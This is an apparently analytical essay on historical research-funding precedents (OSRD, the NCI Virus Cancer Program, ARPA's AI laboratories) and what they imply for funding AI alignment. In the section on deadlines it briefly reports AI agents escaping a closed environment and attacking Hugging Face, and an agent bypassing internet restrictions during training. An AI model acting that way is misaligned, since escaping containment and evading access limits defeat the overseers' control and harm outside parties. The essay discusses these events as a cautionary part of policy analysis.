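Radar started from a stronger position. Physicists already knew how to send, reflect and detect radio waves, and in autumn 1940 a British delegation brought over the cavity magnetron, the component that made powerful microwave radar possible. OSRD put most of the work into one new laboratory at MIT, which grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 people and improved its designs step by step. The Army and Navy used the radar sets and could see whether they detected aircraft.

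In OSRD's malaria programme, the research that helped most during the war was a careful evaluation of an existing drug. Doctors had long treated malaria with quinine, but Japan captured most of the supply in 1942. OSRD supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds in search of a substitute. One of them, chloroquine, became a revolutionary treatment, but too late for the war. The troops used atabrine, which had been on sale in America since the early 1930s and which soldiers disliked for its side effects. Researchers established that it was reasonably safe and worked out a better dose. General Douglas MacArthur then more or less ordered his men to take it, and malaria had fallen sharply by 1944. Alignment funders with a short deadline might also get more from finding out how well a neglected technique works than from searching for its replacement.

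Vaccines offer something closer to a controlled comparison. Researchers had shown before the war that an influenza vaccine was feasible, and two years after OSRD's medical committee began its work, the country could produce ten million doses for the Army. For anthrax, Sampat notes, a lack of pre-war basic research limited what anyone could do. The agency, the customer and the urgency were the same, so the difference in prior knowledge is an obvious suspect. (Anthrax may also just have been a harder problem.)

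### Why research in a crisis calls for different policy

Economists usually justify public money for research with an argument from Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow: companies spend too little on it because the results are uncertain and others can copy them. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, find this a poor guide to a crisis, in which the aim is to stop a specific disaster before the losses mount. Spending too much on research then does far less harm than spending too little. In the most extreme cases, there may be no long run unless something works in the short run, so it can make sense to accept waste or give up some later benefit for speed.

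Urgency can justify funding several approaches at once. Suppose a problem has five possible solutions, each with an independent 40% chance of working. A funder with plenty of time can try them one after another and stop at the first success. If there is time for only one round of attempts, funding a single approach gives a 40% chance of success, while funding all five gives a 92% chance. Most of the money will go to approaches that nobody uses, but the extra 52 percentage points may be worth it.

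Parallel work requires coordination. Without it, several teams may pursue the same idea while nobody tries another, or one team may repeat a failure that another did not report. Gross and Sampat also favour building production capacity before anyone knows whether the product works. James Conant, one of Bush's deputies, thought basic research should be done before a crisis, and that during one "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account".

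Gross and Sampat do not recommend OSRD as a model for every big problem. They share the doubts of Foray and colleagues about climate policy, and add that in the COVID-19 pandemic, too, private companies and individuals were left to do much of the work of adopting solutions, in a more divided country. Research capacity is spread over many more companies and countries than in 1940, so a single agency would find it harder to direct. They ask, without answering, whether there are failed crisis programmes to learn from. The question matters because OSRD's best-known programmes, like the inventions in TRACES, are ones that succeeded.

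### Whether alignment has what OSRD had

OSRD's successful projects all started from usable science, had a user who wanted the result, and had a test that showed whether it worked.

Alignment has some usable science. Developers know how to train models on human feedback and look for many kinds of bad behaviour, and they can improve these techniques step by step, as the engineers at MIT improved radar. But there is no accepted theory of how to control a system much more capable than its overseers. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a non-profit research group led by people from cryptography and other fields, wants to begin with rigorous definitions of "safe" and proofs of what is and isn't achievable. RESI has an interest in saying that these foundations are missing, but if they are missing, this part of alignment is closer to the anthrax vaccine than to the influenza vaccine.

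The users of alignment research would be the AI companies, which are less committed than the Army was, since a safer method may make their models less capable. According to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* (August 2026), some researchers inside the leading laboratories say that commercial pressure already outweighs safety concerns. The Army badly wanted to be rid of malaria and had a drug that worked, Atabrine, but getting soldiers to take it still required something close to an order from a general. No one has comparable authority over all the companies that build frontier models.

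The biggest gap in the precedent is that alignment has no decisive test. Singh (2026) explains in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that testing can reveal failures in an AI system but cannot prove that no serious safety problems remain. A bomb that doesn't explode has plainly failed, but a model that behaves well in every test may be aligned, or may not yet have encountered the situation in which it would misbehave.

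This weakens the case for redundancy as well. The 92% in the example holds only if somebody can tell which of the five approaches worked. OSRD could drop the centrifuge because engineers could compare it with its rivals. A funder who pays for five approaches to aligning a very capable model but can't tell which succeeded has spent five times as much and still has to guess. This is mostly not a problem for failures that researchers can already measure.

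### A Manhattan Project for AI safety

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) shows that comparisons between AI and the atomic bomb are now widespread in American policy. These comparisons often concern a race to build powerful AI. In 2024, for example, a congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Calls for a similar project to make AI safe are a separate proposal, though a few people want both.

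The economist Samuel Hammond gave the fullest version in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He proposed that the government should:

- make the leading AI companies disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules;
- build secure data centres with no connection to outside networks;
- compel the companies to work together on alignment, and to train and test risky models inside those centres;
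- let outside scientists study the internal workings of large models;
- provide computing for the government's own AI systems.

In the Las Vegas Review-Journal article *How Trump can make AI safe*, Judd Rosenblatt, who runs a technology company, calls for much more money for neglected approaches to alignment, with many pursued at once.

These proposals have considerable merit. If powerful AI is a few years away, ordinary grant-making is too slow, and a large budget could pay for parallel work of the kind OSRD thought worthwhile when it was unsure of the answer. Unlike a foundation, a government can also require companies to share information, give outsiders access to models and adopt a safety method, which would partly supply the committed user that alignment lacks. Hammond's plan resembles OSRD at least as much as it resembles the bomb project, because it covers coordination, access and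 testing as well as research.

Martin and Halina object to the analogy itself. They were writing about projects to build AI, but their main point applies at least as strongly to making it safe. Like Mills, they argue that the hard science came before the Manhattan Project, which began in 1942, and they conclude that a crash programme in a field whose principles are unknown would be a much riskier investment. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) more or less concedes that the principles of AI safety are unknown, since it says nobody has any idea how to guarantee that an AI system is safe.

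The history of OSRD partly weakens this objection. If we date the work from 1940 rather than 1942, an urgent government programme did pay for fundamental physics, including the first chain reaction, and had a bomb five years later. Gross and Sampat describe fission as an exception that OSRD made because the possible benefit was so large. But the physicists of 1940 already agreed on what to measure and how, whereas alignment researchers often don't. The precedent therefore supports urgent basic research on well-posed questions, but gives no reason to expect that a large budget will produce those questions.

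OSRD also kept the fission budget small until it had evidence, and it asked for pilot plants only after seeking an outside review. The same could work for alignment, with modest funding for many approaches now and a large programme for any that produces results people can check. Starting with $24 billion, Hammond's estimate of the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money, would skip the stage in which OSRD learned what to build.

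Hammond wanted the government to use a budget of that size to train models far more powerful than companies could afford, so that it could discover their dangers years early. In 2023 he put the cost of training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at no more than $200 million, so the plan looked cheap. Rosenblatt later claimed, without giving a source, that $200 billion had gone into training AI models in 2024 alone. Even if that figure is several times too high, getting years ahead of the companies would now cost a government far more. A project that succeeded might also bring the danger closer, since its methods could leak or show companies what was possible.

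### Who sets the deadline

The scientists working on the atomic bomb believed that Germany's progress set their deadline. They couldn't slow the German programme from their laboratories, so they could only work faster. AI developers are in a different position, because they would themselves build and deploy the dangerous system that alignment research has to be ready for.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of controlling the pace of frontier AI. According to El Patagónico's *Más de 1.100 expertos en IA reclaman poner límites a su desarrollo*, the signatories included 550 people from Anthropic, 369 from OpenAI and 202 from Google, and Anthropic and OpenAI also backed the letter as companies.

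The same month, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had broken out of a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, August 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August (OpenAI, September 2026, *Path to Astra*). Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks (Anthropic, August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*).

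In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Common Dreams' *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment* describes it as a call for a global slowdown. Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that. Evaluators may make development safer, but they do not slow it down by themselves. The other two proposals would slow it down, but neither company could carry them out alone.

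OpenAI went further later that month, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use (Press Trust of India, September 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). President Trump, however, vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). So the government that the letter had asked for help declined to slow anything down, although it agreed to a voluntary accord with six companies on internal controls and outside audits.

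The pressure continued in the autumn. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reports another resignation, by a Google engineer helping to design faster AI chips, and a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. The issue still ranked only 22nd of 39 in importance to voters, and Mowshowitz doubts that opinion is quite as strong as the polls suggest. In December, Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) drew the lesson from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence over what they build and are responsible for how they use it.

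Competition arguably makes the deadline external after all. If Anthropic stops, OpenAI or Google will carry on, and if all three stop, a company in another country may continue. Coxon himself said that competition makes safety harder to prioritise. Anthropic appears to accept this reasoning, because in February it dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, February 2026, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). New competitors also keep arriving. Singh reports that researchers founded 29 independent AI laboratories in two years and raised $23 billion for them.

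This argument is strong for any one company but much weaker for all of them together. The Allies could not have agreed with Germany that both sides would slow down. AI companies can talk to each other, their governments can negotiate, and much of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter asks for the means to do so. The companies would probably need a government's help, if only for legal reasons. Merck wanted clearance before it shared penicillin data even during the war, and rivals who agreed to delay their products would face more legal risk. As long as the American government refuses to help, each company has to treat the deadline largely as fixed. But the refusal is a political decision that voters or a bad enough accident could change.

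People in a race can also be wrong about their rivals. Martin and Halina point out that the German bomb project was nowhere near a working weapon by the end of the war. The Allied scientists had good reason to fear it and no way of knowing how far along it was, but they were working to a deadline that didn't exist. A company or government that cites a competitor as its reason for not slowing down should have some evidence of how close the competitor is.

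Bush could only speed up research, so it was reasonable for him to drop nearly everything that wouldn't be useful before the war ended. An alignment funder can also try to delay the deadline, for instance by funding research on how to verify that companies are keeping to an agreed pace. Its grants could bring the deadline closer, too. Better radar didn't make a German attack come sooner, but if Dai is right about legible problems, solving one of them could make a company comfortable deploying a dangerous model sooner.

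The pauses so far have been far too short to matter for slow research, since two weeks is about 0.4% of a nine-year lag. But if the deadline is six years away, an agreement that delayed it by four years would let research with a nine-year lag be ready in time. A funder who had followed Bush's rule would already have cancelled that research.

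## Aiming at a target before the science was known: the Virus Cancer Program

In 1964 the US National Cancer Institute (NCI), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), started a large directed programme to find viruses that cause cancer in people and to make vaccines against them. Scientists disagreed about whether such viruses existed and, unlike the physicists who studied fission for OSRD, had not agreed on what to measure. If alignment is pre-paradigmatic, this programme is a closer precedent than the atomic bomb.

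### Starting without agreement

Peyton Rous showed in 1911 that a virus could give chickens tumours, but few cancer researchers took much interest until the 1950s, when Ludwik Gross and others found viruses that caused leukaemia in mice. There were good reasons to doubt that viruses also caused cancer in people. Human cancer doesn't spread through a school as measles does, and nobody could ethically test the idea by infecting someone with a suspected cancer virus.

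The polio vaccine made the idea look more practical. Robin Scheffler, a historian at MIT, told the Cancer History Project that the vaccine had arrived much sooner than most experts predicted, which convinced people at the NCI that they could reach ambitious goals if they spent enough. The vaccine also left a number of polio virologists looking for something else to work on.

Scheffler searched the scientific literature and congressional records for a discovery that had persuaded scientists to support a programme costing billions in today's money, but couldn't find one. He compares the programme to a moonshot "building a rocket for a planet people couldn't agree was even out there". For every advocate there were several prominent sceptics, including the virologist Macfarlane Burnet, who thought there was no proof of a link between viruses and cancer.

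The institute's leaders argued that too many people were dying of cancer to wait for scientists to agree that there was a human cancer virus. Carl Baker, who led the programme and was director of the NCI by 1971, would stand up at meetings and count how many people had died of cancer in the last few minutes. The leaders said that the institute, like the Manhattan Project and NASA, had to prepare for every stage at once, from discovering the virus to mass-producing the vaccine. The death toll was a very good reason to spend money on cancer, but it wasn't evidence that viruses were the cause. People who want a crash programme on alignment now make a similar argument from urgency.

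### Contracts, money and complaints

NIH normally funded research through grants to scientists who had chosen their own questions and whose proposals had passed peer review. The NCI ran the virus programme on contracts, which let its officials specify the work. Baker, in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*, calls the programme's planning method the Convergence Technique. It broke the search for a vaccine into phases and linked them in large charts.

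Nicholas Wade's *Special Virus Cancer Program* (1971), an investigation for the journal *Science*, traces the program's use of contracts to the NCI's earlier search for cancer drugs, which had the unwritten motto "Nothing too stupid to test". Contracts suit drug screening because a contractor can run the same test on thousands of compounds and the results are easy to interpret. They suit a search for causes less well, because part of the work is deciding what the test should be.

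The program's budget grew from $10 million in 1964 to $36 million in fiscal 1971, about 16% of the National Cancer Institute's total of $228 million. Three officials, Robert Manaker, Robert Huebner and George Todaro, controlled most of it. Each had at least as much money to award as the committee that reviewed virology grants for all of NIH. Huebner and Todaro also ran their own laboratories in the field they were funding.

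Panels that included outside scientists were supposed to check the contracts. Of the nine people on Huebner's panel, six held contracts from the programme (five of them from Huebner) and two worked for the NCI. Members often received the papers on the morning of the meeting. They had to justify a no vote in writing but could vote yes without explanation, and abstentions counted with the majority.

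Almost all the scientists Wade interviewed asked him not to name them, many because they feared for their funding. They complained that the contractors were mediocre, that officials announced progress to please Congress, and that critics stayed outside the programme while "everyone rushes lemming-like in the same direction". One insider thought grants could have paid for the same work at a sixth to a tenth of the cost, while Huebner claimed that discovery was going 10 to 20 times faster than it would have without the programme. Neither man had data to support his estimate. Anonymous complaints from people competing for the same money deserve some suspicion, although several of the critics held contracts, and the review panel was a bad arrangement regardless of who complained about it.

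In 1971 three teams of contractors each announced a probable human cancer virus. Scientists in Huebner's camp said the first, from Houston, was a mouse virus contaminating the sample. Their rivals said the second, from Huebner's own contractors, was a cat virus. A team working for yet another official made the third announcement in direct reaction to the second. The programme had no agreed minimum standard for claiming to have found a human cancer virus.

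### The Zinder report

In 1973 the board that advised the NCI asked nine scientists under the geneticist Norton Zinder to review the programme. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* covered their conclusions in March 1974. The committee thought viruses probably caused some human cancers, and it did not object to the amount of money spent on the programme.

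They objected to who received the money and who decided. In one year the programme distributed $42 million through 131 contracts, while the NCI's ordinary virology grants provided $7 million for about 100 projects. The average contract was therefore worth about $320,000 and the average grant $70,000. So the programme dominated the NCI's spending on the subject but supported only a small fraction of the scientists who could have contributed. People who reviewed contracts tended to hold them already or get them later, and renewal was almost automatic. Zinder's committee wrote that since 1964 the targets had become fuzzy while the money grew, until the programme seemed "an end in itself".

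The committee recommended that the NCI should:

- end every existing contract within three years and invite anyone to compete for the money;
- fill more than half of each review group with outsiders, most of them at first from outside the programme;
- take the leaders of those groups from outside the institute, and let the groups refuse proposals and suggest new ones;
- give viruses, cells and other supplies to any scientist with a good use for them.

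It favored keeping coordination between laboratories, mass production of supplies, and some testing that could never have won a grant. These were the parts of central direction that didn't require knowing the answer in advance.

Officials replied in June, in a statement republished by the Cancer History Project (1974), that the contracts employed about 2,290 people, who had produced 1,183 publications in a year, and that the law allowed contracts only for work the government had specified. Zinder's committee had called it destructive to assume that scientists already had most of the basic information they needed. The officials answered that they had never thought the problem would be solved quickly. But in July 1975, The Cancer Letter's *Anticancer Vaccine Trials Due In Three-Four Years* reported a prediction by John Moloney, the head of the programme, that a cancer vaccine would be ready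 for clinical trials within three to four years.

### How it ended

Moloney did make many of the changes. He broke up the three officials' branches, separated the institute's own laboratories from the contracts, and set up new review committees. The program's goal also changed. In October 1976 he told the NCI's board that his scientists were no longer concerned only with finding a "nice little round virus particle" and turning it into a vaccine. They were studying how a normal cell becomes malignant.

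According to The Cancer Letter's *Move Starts To Strip Anticancer Drug Regulation From FDA* (1976), Philippe Shubik, a board member who worked on cancer-causing chemicals, reminded his colleagues that under the original plan the programme was to end if its findings were negative. He thought they had been negative. Another member defended the contracts, arguing that virus research did badly when it had to compete for grants. Benno Schmidt, who chaired the President's Cancer Panel, replied that it did badly because many scientists felt the field wasn't ready.

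The critics won after much of their case had weakened. Arthur Upton, who became director of the NCI in 1977, decided to phase out contracts for basic research, and The Cancer Letter's *Moloney Out As Viral Oncology Chief* (1978) reported the change in leadership that January. Contract funding fell from a peak of about $44 million in 1975 to $32.1 million in fiscal 1979. The Cancer Letter's *Virology Contract Phaseout To Cut $5 Million In FY 1980* noted that the contracts were by then supporting some superb basic research. One argument for closing the programme was that it had done its job, since there were now enough good virologists with good ideas to compete for grants.

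### Failure or success?

The programme ended without a vaccine, and nobody had confirmed any of the viruses announced in 1971 as a cause of human cancer. In *The molecular understanding of cancer*, Pierotti (2017) gives the usual explanation for the failure of the wider "war on cancer" that President Nixon declared that year: scientists still knew too little about the disease and were arguing over whether viruses caused it. On this reading, a funder who sets a practical goal for an immature field will mostly get activity rather than progress, and should fund a range of basic research until researchers know more.

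However, the goal itself was less foolish than it seemed in 1978. *Viral oncogenesis in cancer* recounts that scientists identified a virus called HTLV-1 in patients with a rare blood cancer in 1980, and found two types of human papillomavirus in cervical cancer in 1983. Vaccines against papillomavirus and hepatitis B now prevent cancers of the cervix and liver, much as the NCI had hoped.

Part of the trouble was that the programme's contractors worked mainly on RNA viruses, whereas papillomaviruses and the hepatitis B virus carry their genes as DNA. In fiscal 1979, the first year with a clear breakdown, about two-thirds of the money for research contracts in the field went to RNA viruses, including the mouse breast-cancer virus. The programme had lost its original leaders by then, so its earlier priorities may have been different, but Wade's informants were already complaining in 1971 about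 a preference for one theory.

Huebner and Todaro's theory, proposed in 1969, was that animals inherit dormant viral genes, including an "oncogene" that can turn a cell cancerous, and that radiation, chemicals or ageing may activate them (details in *Kirsten Ras oncogene*). They were wrong about where the oncogene came from. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and colleagues showed that the cancer gene in Rous's chicken virus was closely related to a gene in normal cells. The virus had picked the gene up from a cell, so scientists could look for the causes of cancer in a cell's own genes, with or without a virus. Scheffler and the sociologist Natalie Aviles give the more favourable reading of the NCI's programme. In *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* (2022), they argue that it led directly to this result and so helped to overturn the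 assumption it rested on.

The programme had other benefits. Research on viruses that cause tumours in animals helped to create the methods of genetic engineering, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Vogt (2026), in *Cancer Genes*, notes that several oncogenes became the basis of successful drugs. AIDS turned out to be caused by a retrovirus, one of the broad family of RNA viruses that the NCI had spent years learning to grow and detect. Baker even says that the programme provided the basis for the discovery of AIDS. He was defending his own work, but he quotes Anthony Fauci, a leading AIDS researcher with no such stake, in support of a similar view.

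Grants were paying for a great deal of virology in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of this would have happened without the programme. In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore discovered reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that retroviruses use to copy their genes into DNA. The programme was paying neither of them at the time, but Baltimore had used virus supplied by the programme, and its officials then made another $4.5 million available for studying the enzyme. A scientist in the field complained to Wade that this had mainly encouraged a lot of terrible papers. It seems fair to credit the programme with speeding up a line of research that others had opened, though nobody knows by how much.

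The supplies are the easiest part of the program to defend because they were useful whichever theory of cancer was right. Zinder's committee wanted to keep them, though it disliked much else about the program.

The favourable reading is only partly encouraging for alignment. On that reading, a directed programme in an immature field can pay off well, but outside its target area and at times nobody planned. The oncogene result came 12 years after the programme began. Scientists isolated the AIDS virus after 19 years, and the first drugs aimed at oncogenes reached patients in the late 1990s, after more than 30 years. That record should reassure a funder who expects dangerous AI in 2050 much more than one who expects it in 2032.

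### The finalization thesis

In the 1970s three German scholars, Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn, proposed a general account of when outside goals can direct a science. They called it finalization, from the Latin *finis*, meaning end or purpose. They drew on the historian Thomas Kuhn, who had argued that a mature science works within a shared paradigm, which alignment may lack.

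*Finalization in Science* (Schäfer, 1983) argues that a science typically begins with an exploratory phase, before any theory organises the field. Once it has a working paradigm, its own unsolved problems mostly determine what researchers study next, and outside goals get in the way. Eventually the basic theory may become so complete that small changes can't improve it, at which point the book calls it a "closed theory". Researchers can then develop the science in several directions, and society's goals can determine which ones they pursue because nothing within the science does.

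Aerodynamics is a good example. Physicists had equations for the flow of air by the middle of the nineteenth century. Later, people who wanted to build aeroplanes gave theorists a reason to work out what those equations imply close to the surface of a wing. A practical goal guided the development of new theory, so the thesis is more ambitious than the common view that mature science is easier to apply.

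The thesis set off a bitter debate in Germany that lasted until 1982. One published objection is that it was never shown that any theories are complete in an interesting sense. If none are, a funder could wait forever for the phase in which steering is supposed to work best. The objection is less damaging to the other two phases, because a funder can ask whether a field has problems of its own that researchers agree on without believing that any science is ever finished.

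The Virus Cancer Program doesn't fit neatly into one phase. By 1964 virologists knew how to grow viruses, purify them and vaccinate against some of them, but nobody understood the cause of human cancer. The NCI applied methods from a field with a working paradigm to a question that was still exploratory. Its planners may have been overconfident because so many of the boxes on their charts described things that virologists could already do.

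### Is alignment pre-paradigmatic?

By Kuhn's standard, alignment researchers still disagree about a lot. They disagree about what the problem is, and *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* found three ideals under the one name. They disagree about methods, since RESI's cryptographers want definitions and proofs first, while most of the field trains and tests models. They also disagree about what would count as success. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* requires safety in the worst case, which an average score can't establish.

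The scientists Kuhn described also disagreed, but they could usually tell when somebody had solved a problem. Alignment researchers have no such test for systems far more capable than people. Cancer virologists were in a similar position in 1971, when they had three announcements and no common standard for judging them.

A reasonable counterargument is that work on current models has begun to produce a shared science. In 2025, *Emergent Misalignment* reported that a model trained to write insecure code could start behaving badly in conversations unrelated to code. Other groups, including one at OpenAI, reproduced the effect and looked for its cause inside the models. People with very different views of the long-term danger accept that the effect is real. The ten failures in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* also come with public tests, so laboratories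 can compare their fixes. A field in which independent groups can repeat each other's experiments and agree on the results is no longer purely exploratory.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* could support either side. It measured researchers crowding into one approach, which may mean that the field has found its paradigm. They may also have chosen that approach because it is the easiest to publish on or the most useful to companies. Agreement about what to work on is evidence of a paradigm only if researchers agree because the work keeps solving problems they care about.

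Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different systems. The dispute in 1970 was over whether Rous's virus, which nobody doubted gave chickens tumours, was a guide to cancer in people. Some virologists assumed that what was true of animals must be true of humans. Alignment researchers borrow the term "model organisms" from biology for models they have deliberately trained to misbehave. They increasingly share a science of these models and of commercial ones. It is still unsettled whether this science will hold for systems much more capable than their overseers, and more agreement about today's models can't settle that.

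So the finalization thesis has different implications for different parts of the field. Where researchers have repeatable tests and a failure they can define, a funder with a practical goal can probably direct them without much harm. The theory of controlling far more capable systems is exploratory, and nobody should expect it to produce results according to a plan. Mainstream machine learning has something like a working paradigm, built around benchmarks. A funder who hires people from it and asks them to work on worst-case safety should expect them to drift back to the problems they know how to score.

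### What steering does to an unsettled field

The standard complaint about directed programmes is that they draw good scientists away from basic research. Virology had plenty of basic research to draw them from, with NIH spending about $58 million a year on peer-reviewed grants for cancer-related virology when the NCI was spending $42 million on contracts. The complaint is much weaker for alignment, which has no comparable body of accepted basic work. A funder who pays someone to test current models isn't removing that person from a discipline that was close to an answer. Groups working on foundations could still lose staff and money. That would be a real loss, but a loss of variety, since nobody can show that these groups have the right foundations.

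The more serious danger is that a funder fixes the field's questions before anyone knows which ones matter. The NCI's programme shows how this can happen without anyone ordering it. Contractors reviewed other contractors, so reviewers rarely raised doubts about the whole approach. Qualified scientists outside the programme sometimes couldn't get the viruses and cells they needed, which made it easier to study what its officials believed in than anything else. In alignment, a benchmark can have a similar effect. Once a funder has paid for one, experiments that use it cost less and are easier to publish, so students may choose thesis topics that rely on it.

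But within about a dozen years the programme had moved from hunting for a virus to studying the cell's own genes, largely because its scientists had enough freedom to follow results that didn't suit the plan. If the NCI had enforced the rule Shubik remembered and shut everything down at the first negative findings, it would have saved money but might have delayed the oncogene discovery. The same looseness also let the programme drift into being an end in itself, and an official reading progress reports in 1972 would have had trouble telling that drift from a useful change of direction. The best available check was to ask scientists who took no money from the programme whether they used its results, which is roughly what Zinder's committee wanted built into the reviews.

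Leaving the choice to scientists would also have narrowed the questions. In 1978 Upton brought together a group of eminent researchers, and Baruch Blumberg, who had discovered the hepatitis B virus, argued with Baltimore over a vaccine. By Scheffler's account, Baltimore saw little point in one until they understood how the infection led to liver cancer. Blumberg replied that doctors had often made vaccines without understanding the mechanism. Baltimore then said that even preventing every case in Africa wouldn't meet their duty to deal with cancer at home, and the discussion stopped there. Blumberg was right, and the vaccine has become one of the most effective measures against cancer. Peer review also favored fashionable topics. When the contracts closed, an NCI official warned that molecular studies were "red hot" and that people working on less popular viruses might struggle to win grants.

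The old argument over whether to direct scientists or leave them free assumes that, left alone, they will tend to work on the right fundamental questions. There is less reason to believe that in a field without a settled basic science, so the case against steering as such is weaker. An alignment funder should worry more about whether researchers who doubt its preferred approach can find funding elsewhere, because backing that approach does more harm if they can't. Temin and Baltimore could find reverse transcriptase without the programme's money because NIH grants existed, but an alignment researcher with an unfashionable idea may have fewer alternatives.

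### Whether cancer is a fair comparison

Cancer research is a poor guide to alignment because cancer already exists. Doctors can count its victims, take samples of it and test treatments, whereas nobody can take a sample of a system that hasn't been built. This difference makes the precedent more worrying. Even with tumours to examine and animals to experiment on, well-funded virologists spent years disagreeing about whether they had found what they were looking for. Alignment researchers who study systems far more capable than today's have only stand-ins to work with.

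Another difference, this one in alignment's favour, is that AI systems are manufactured, and their developers can copy, alter and rerun them and record everything that happens inside them. The NCI's contractors needed about $1 million to make a gram of one viral protein. Experiments on AI systems cost much less, which should let researchers discard bad ideas faster if they can test those ideas on current models.

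The Virus Cancer Program is least comparable to alignment research in the value of late or partial success. Cancer kills people every year, so a vaccine that arrives 20 years late still protects people who would have fallen ill afterwards, and one that works on a single kind of tumour is worth having. It therefore makes sense to judge the program a good investment in hindsight. But if a company deploys a dangerous AI system before anyone knows how to control it, a method that arrives 20 years later may come after everyone has died. The cancer precedent is a much better guide for someone who expects less drastic accidents that developers could learn and recover from.

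## Fields with one dominant funder: ARPA's AI laboratories and Gates-funded malaria research

In the 1960s, the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) was a dominant funder of American AI research, meaning that most of its grantees could not have replaced its funding if it had withdrawn. AI researchers who disagreed with ARPA had far fewer other sources of funding than cancer virologists, who could apply for an ordinary NIH grant if they disliked the NCI's contracts.

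A dominant funder can harm a field by leaving or by changing what it funds, because good research may then stop for reasons unrelated to its quality. It can also do harm by staying, if researchers come to share its opinions or keep quiet about their doubts. A remedy for one of these harms may not address the other.

### How ARPA chose its AI projects

AI research began with several small funders. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 towards the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched the field, and IBM and Bell Laboratories employed some of its organisers. The Air Force paid for nearly all the work on Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. At MIT, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky got a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine through a spoken agreement with the head of a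 military-funded electronics laboratory. IBM soon lost interest, and an internal report in about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI.

ARPA opened its Information Processing Techniques Office in 1962 under J.C.R. Licklider, who considered AI a key to better military command-and-control systems. The office put most of its AI money into MIT, the Carnegie Institute of Technology (later Carnegie Mellon), Stanford and, from 1966, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). A handful of managers, themselves computer researchers, gave large budgets to people they trusted without sending proposals out for peer review. Project MAC, which developed computers that many people could use at once, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. This AI spending, about $770,000 a year, would have paid for about a hundred Dartmouth workshops.

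Licklider's categories were so broad that McCarthy, Minsky and Carnegie's Allen Newell could treat their research as free of immediate applications for the first 10 to 15 years. ARPA steered by choosing the laboratories and largely let them choose the problems. The wartime OSRD had done nearly the opposite, controlling the problems and leaving the methods to its contractors.

This was a very good way to start a field. Student numbers at the laboratories grew quickly, and tools that researchers built for AI, such as McCarthy's programming language LISP, influenced ordinary software for decades. Newell said that nothing like ARPA's support had been "in our wildest imaginings".

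ARPA was less good at supporting ideas that its favoured laboratories didn't share. The National Research Council traces many of the capabilities of later speech-recognition systems to statisticians, electrical engineers and information theorists. These researchers often didn't consider their work AI, and industry paid for some of it. Neural networks, which today's AI models are built from, fared even worse. Minsky had written his doctoral thesis on them in 1954, but in 1969 he and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, an influential critique of simple networks, and the main American laboratories largely ignored the approach until the 1980s.

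Neural network research was also held back because computers were too slow for large networks and few researchers knew of a good way to train networks with several layers, so ARPA was not solely to blame. A second funder of similar size but with different priorities would probably have kept more people working on networks until computers were faster and better training methods were widely known. Nobody knows how much sooner modern AI would then have arrived, or whether that would have been good.

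### What the Mansfield Amendment did

Mike Mansfield, the US Senate majority leader, thought the Defense Department was funding too much science that had little to do with defence, and that civilian agencies should take it over. In November 1969 his amendment became section 203 of that year's military procurement law, which barred the department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". Congress relaxed the test a year later, requiring only that the Secretary of Defense consider a project to have a potential relationship to a military function.

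The strict wording therefore covered a single budget year, and the department decided that only a few per cent of its projects failed the test. The indirect effect on AI was probably larger, because managers who had to defend every project in military terms had a reason to prefer those that were easy to defend. ARPA's support for SRI's robot, Shakey, ended in 1972. Shakey had required basic research on planning, language and machine vision, some of which is still in use. But the National Research Council says that SRI's programme drew heavy criticism because ARPA's expectations had changed.

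From 1971, ARPA also spent about $3 million a year for five years on computers that could understand speech. It set a specific target, including a vocabulary of 1,000 words. A Carnegie Mellon system called Harpy met the target in 1976, but ARPA declined to pay for a follow-up. By then the agency had a new director, George Heilmeier, who pressed the AI laboratories to explain how the military would use their work.

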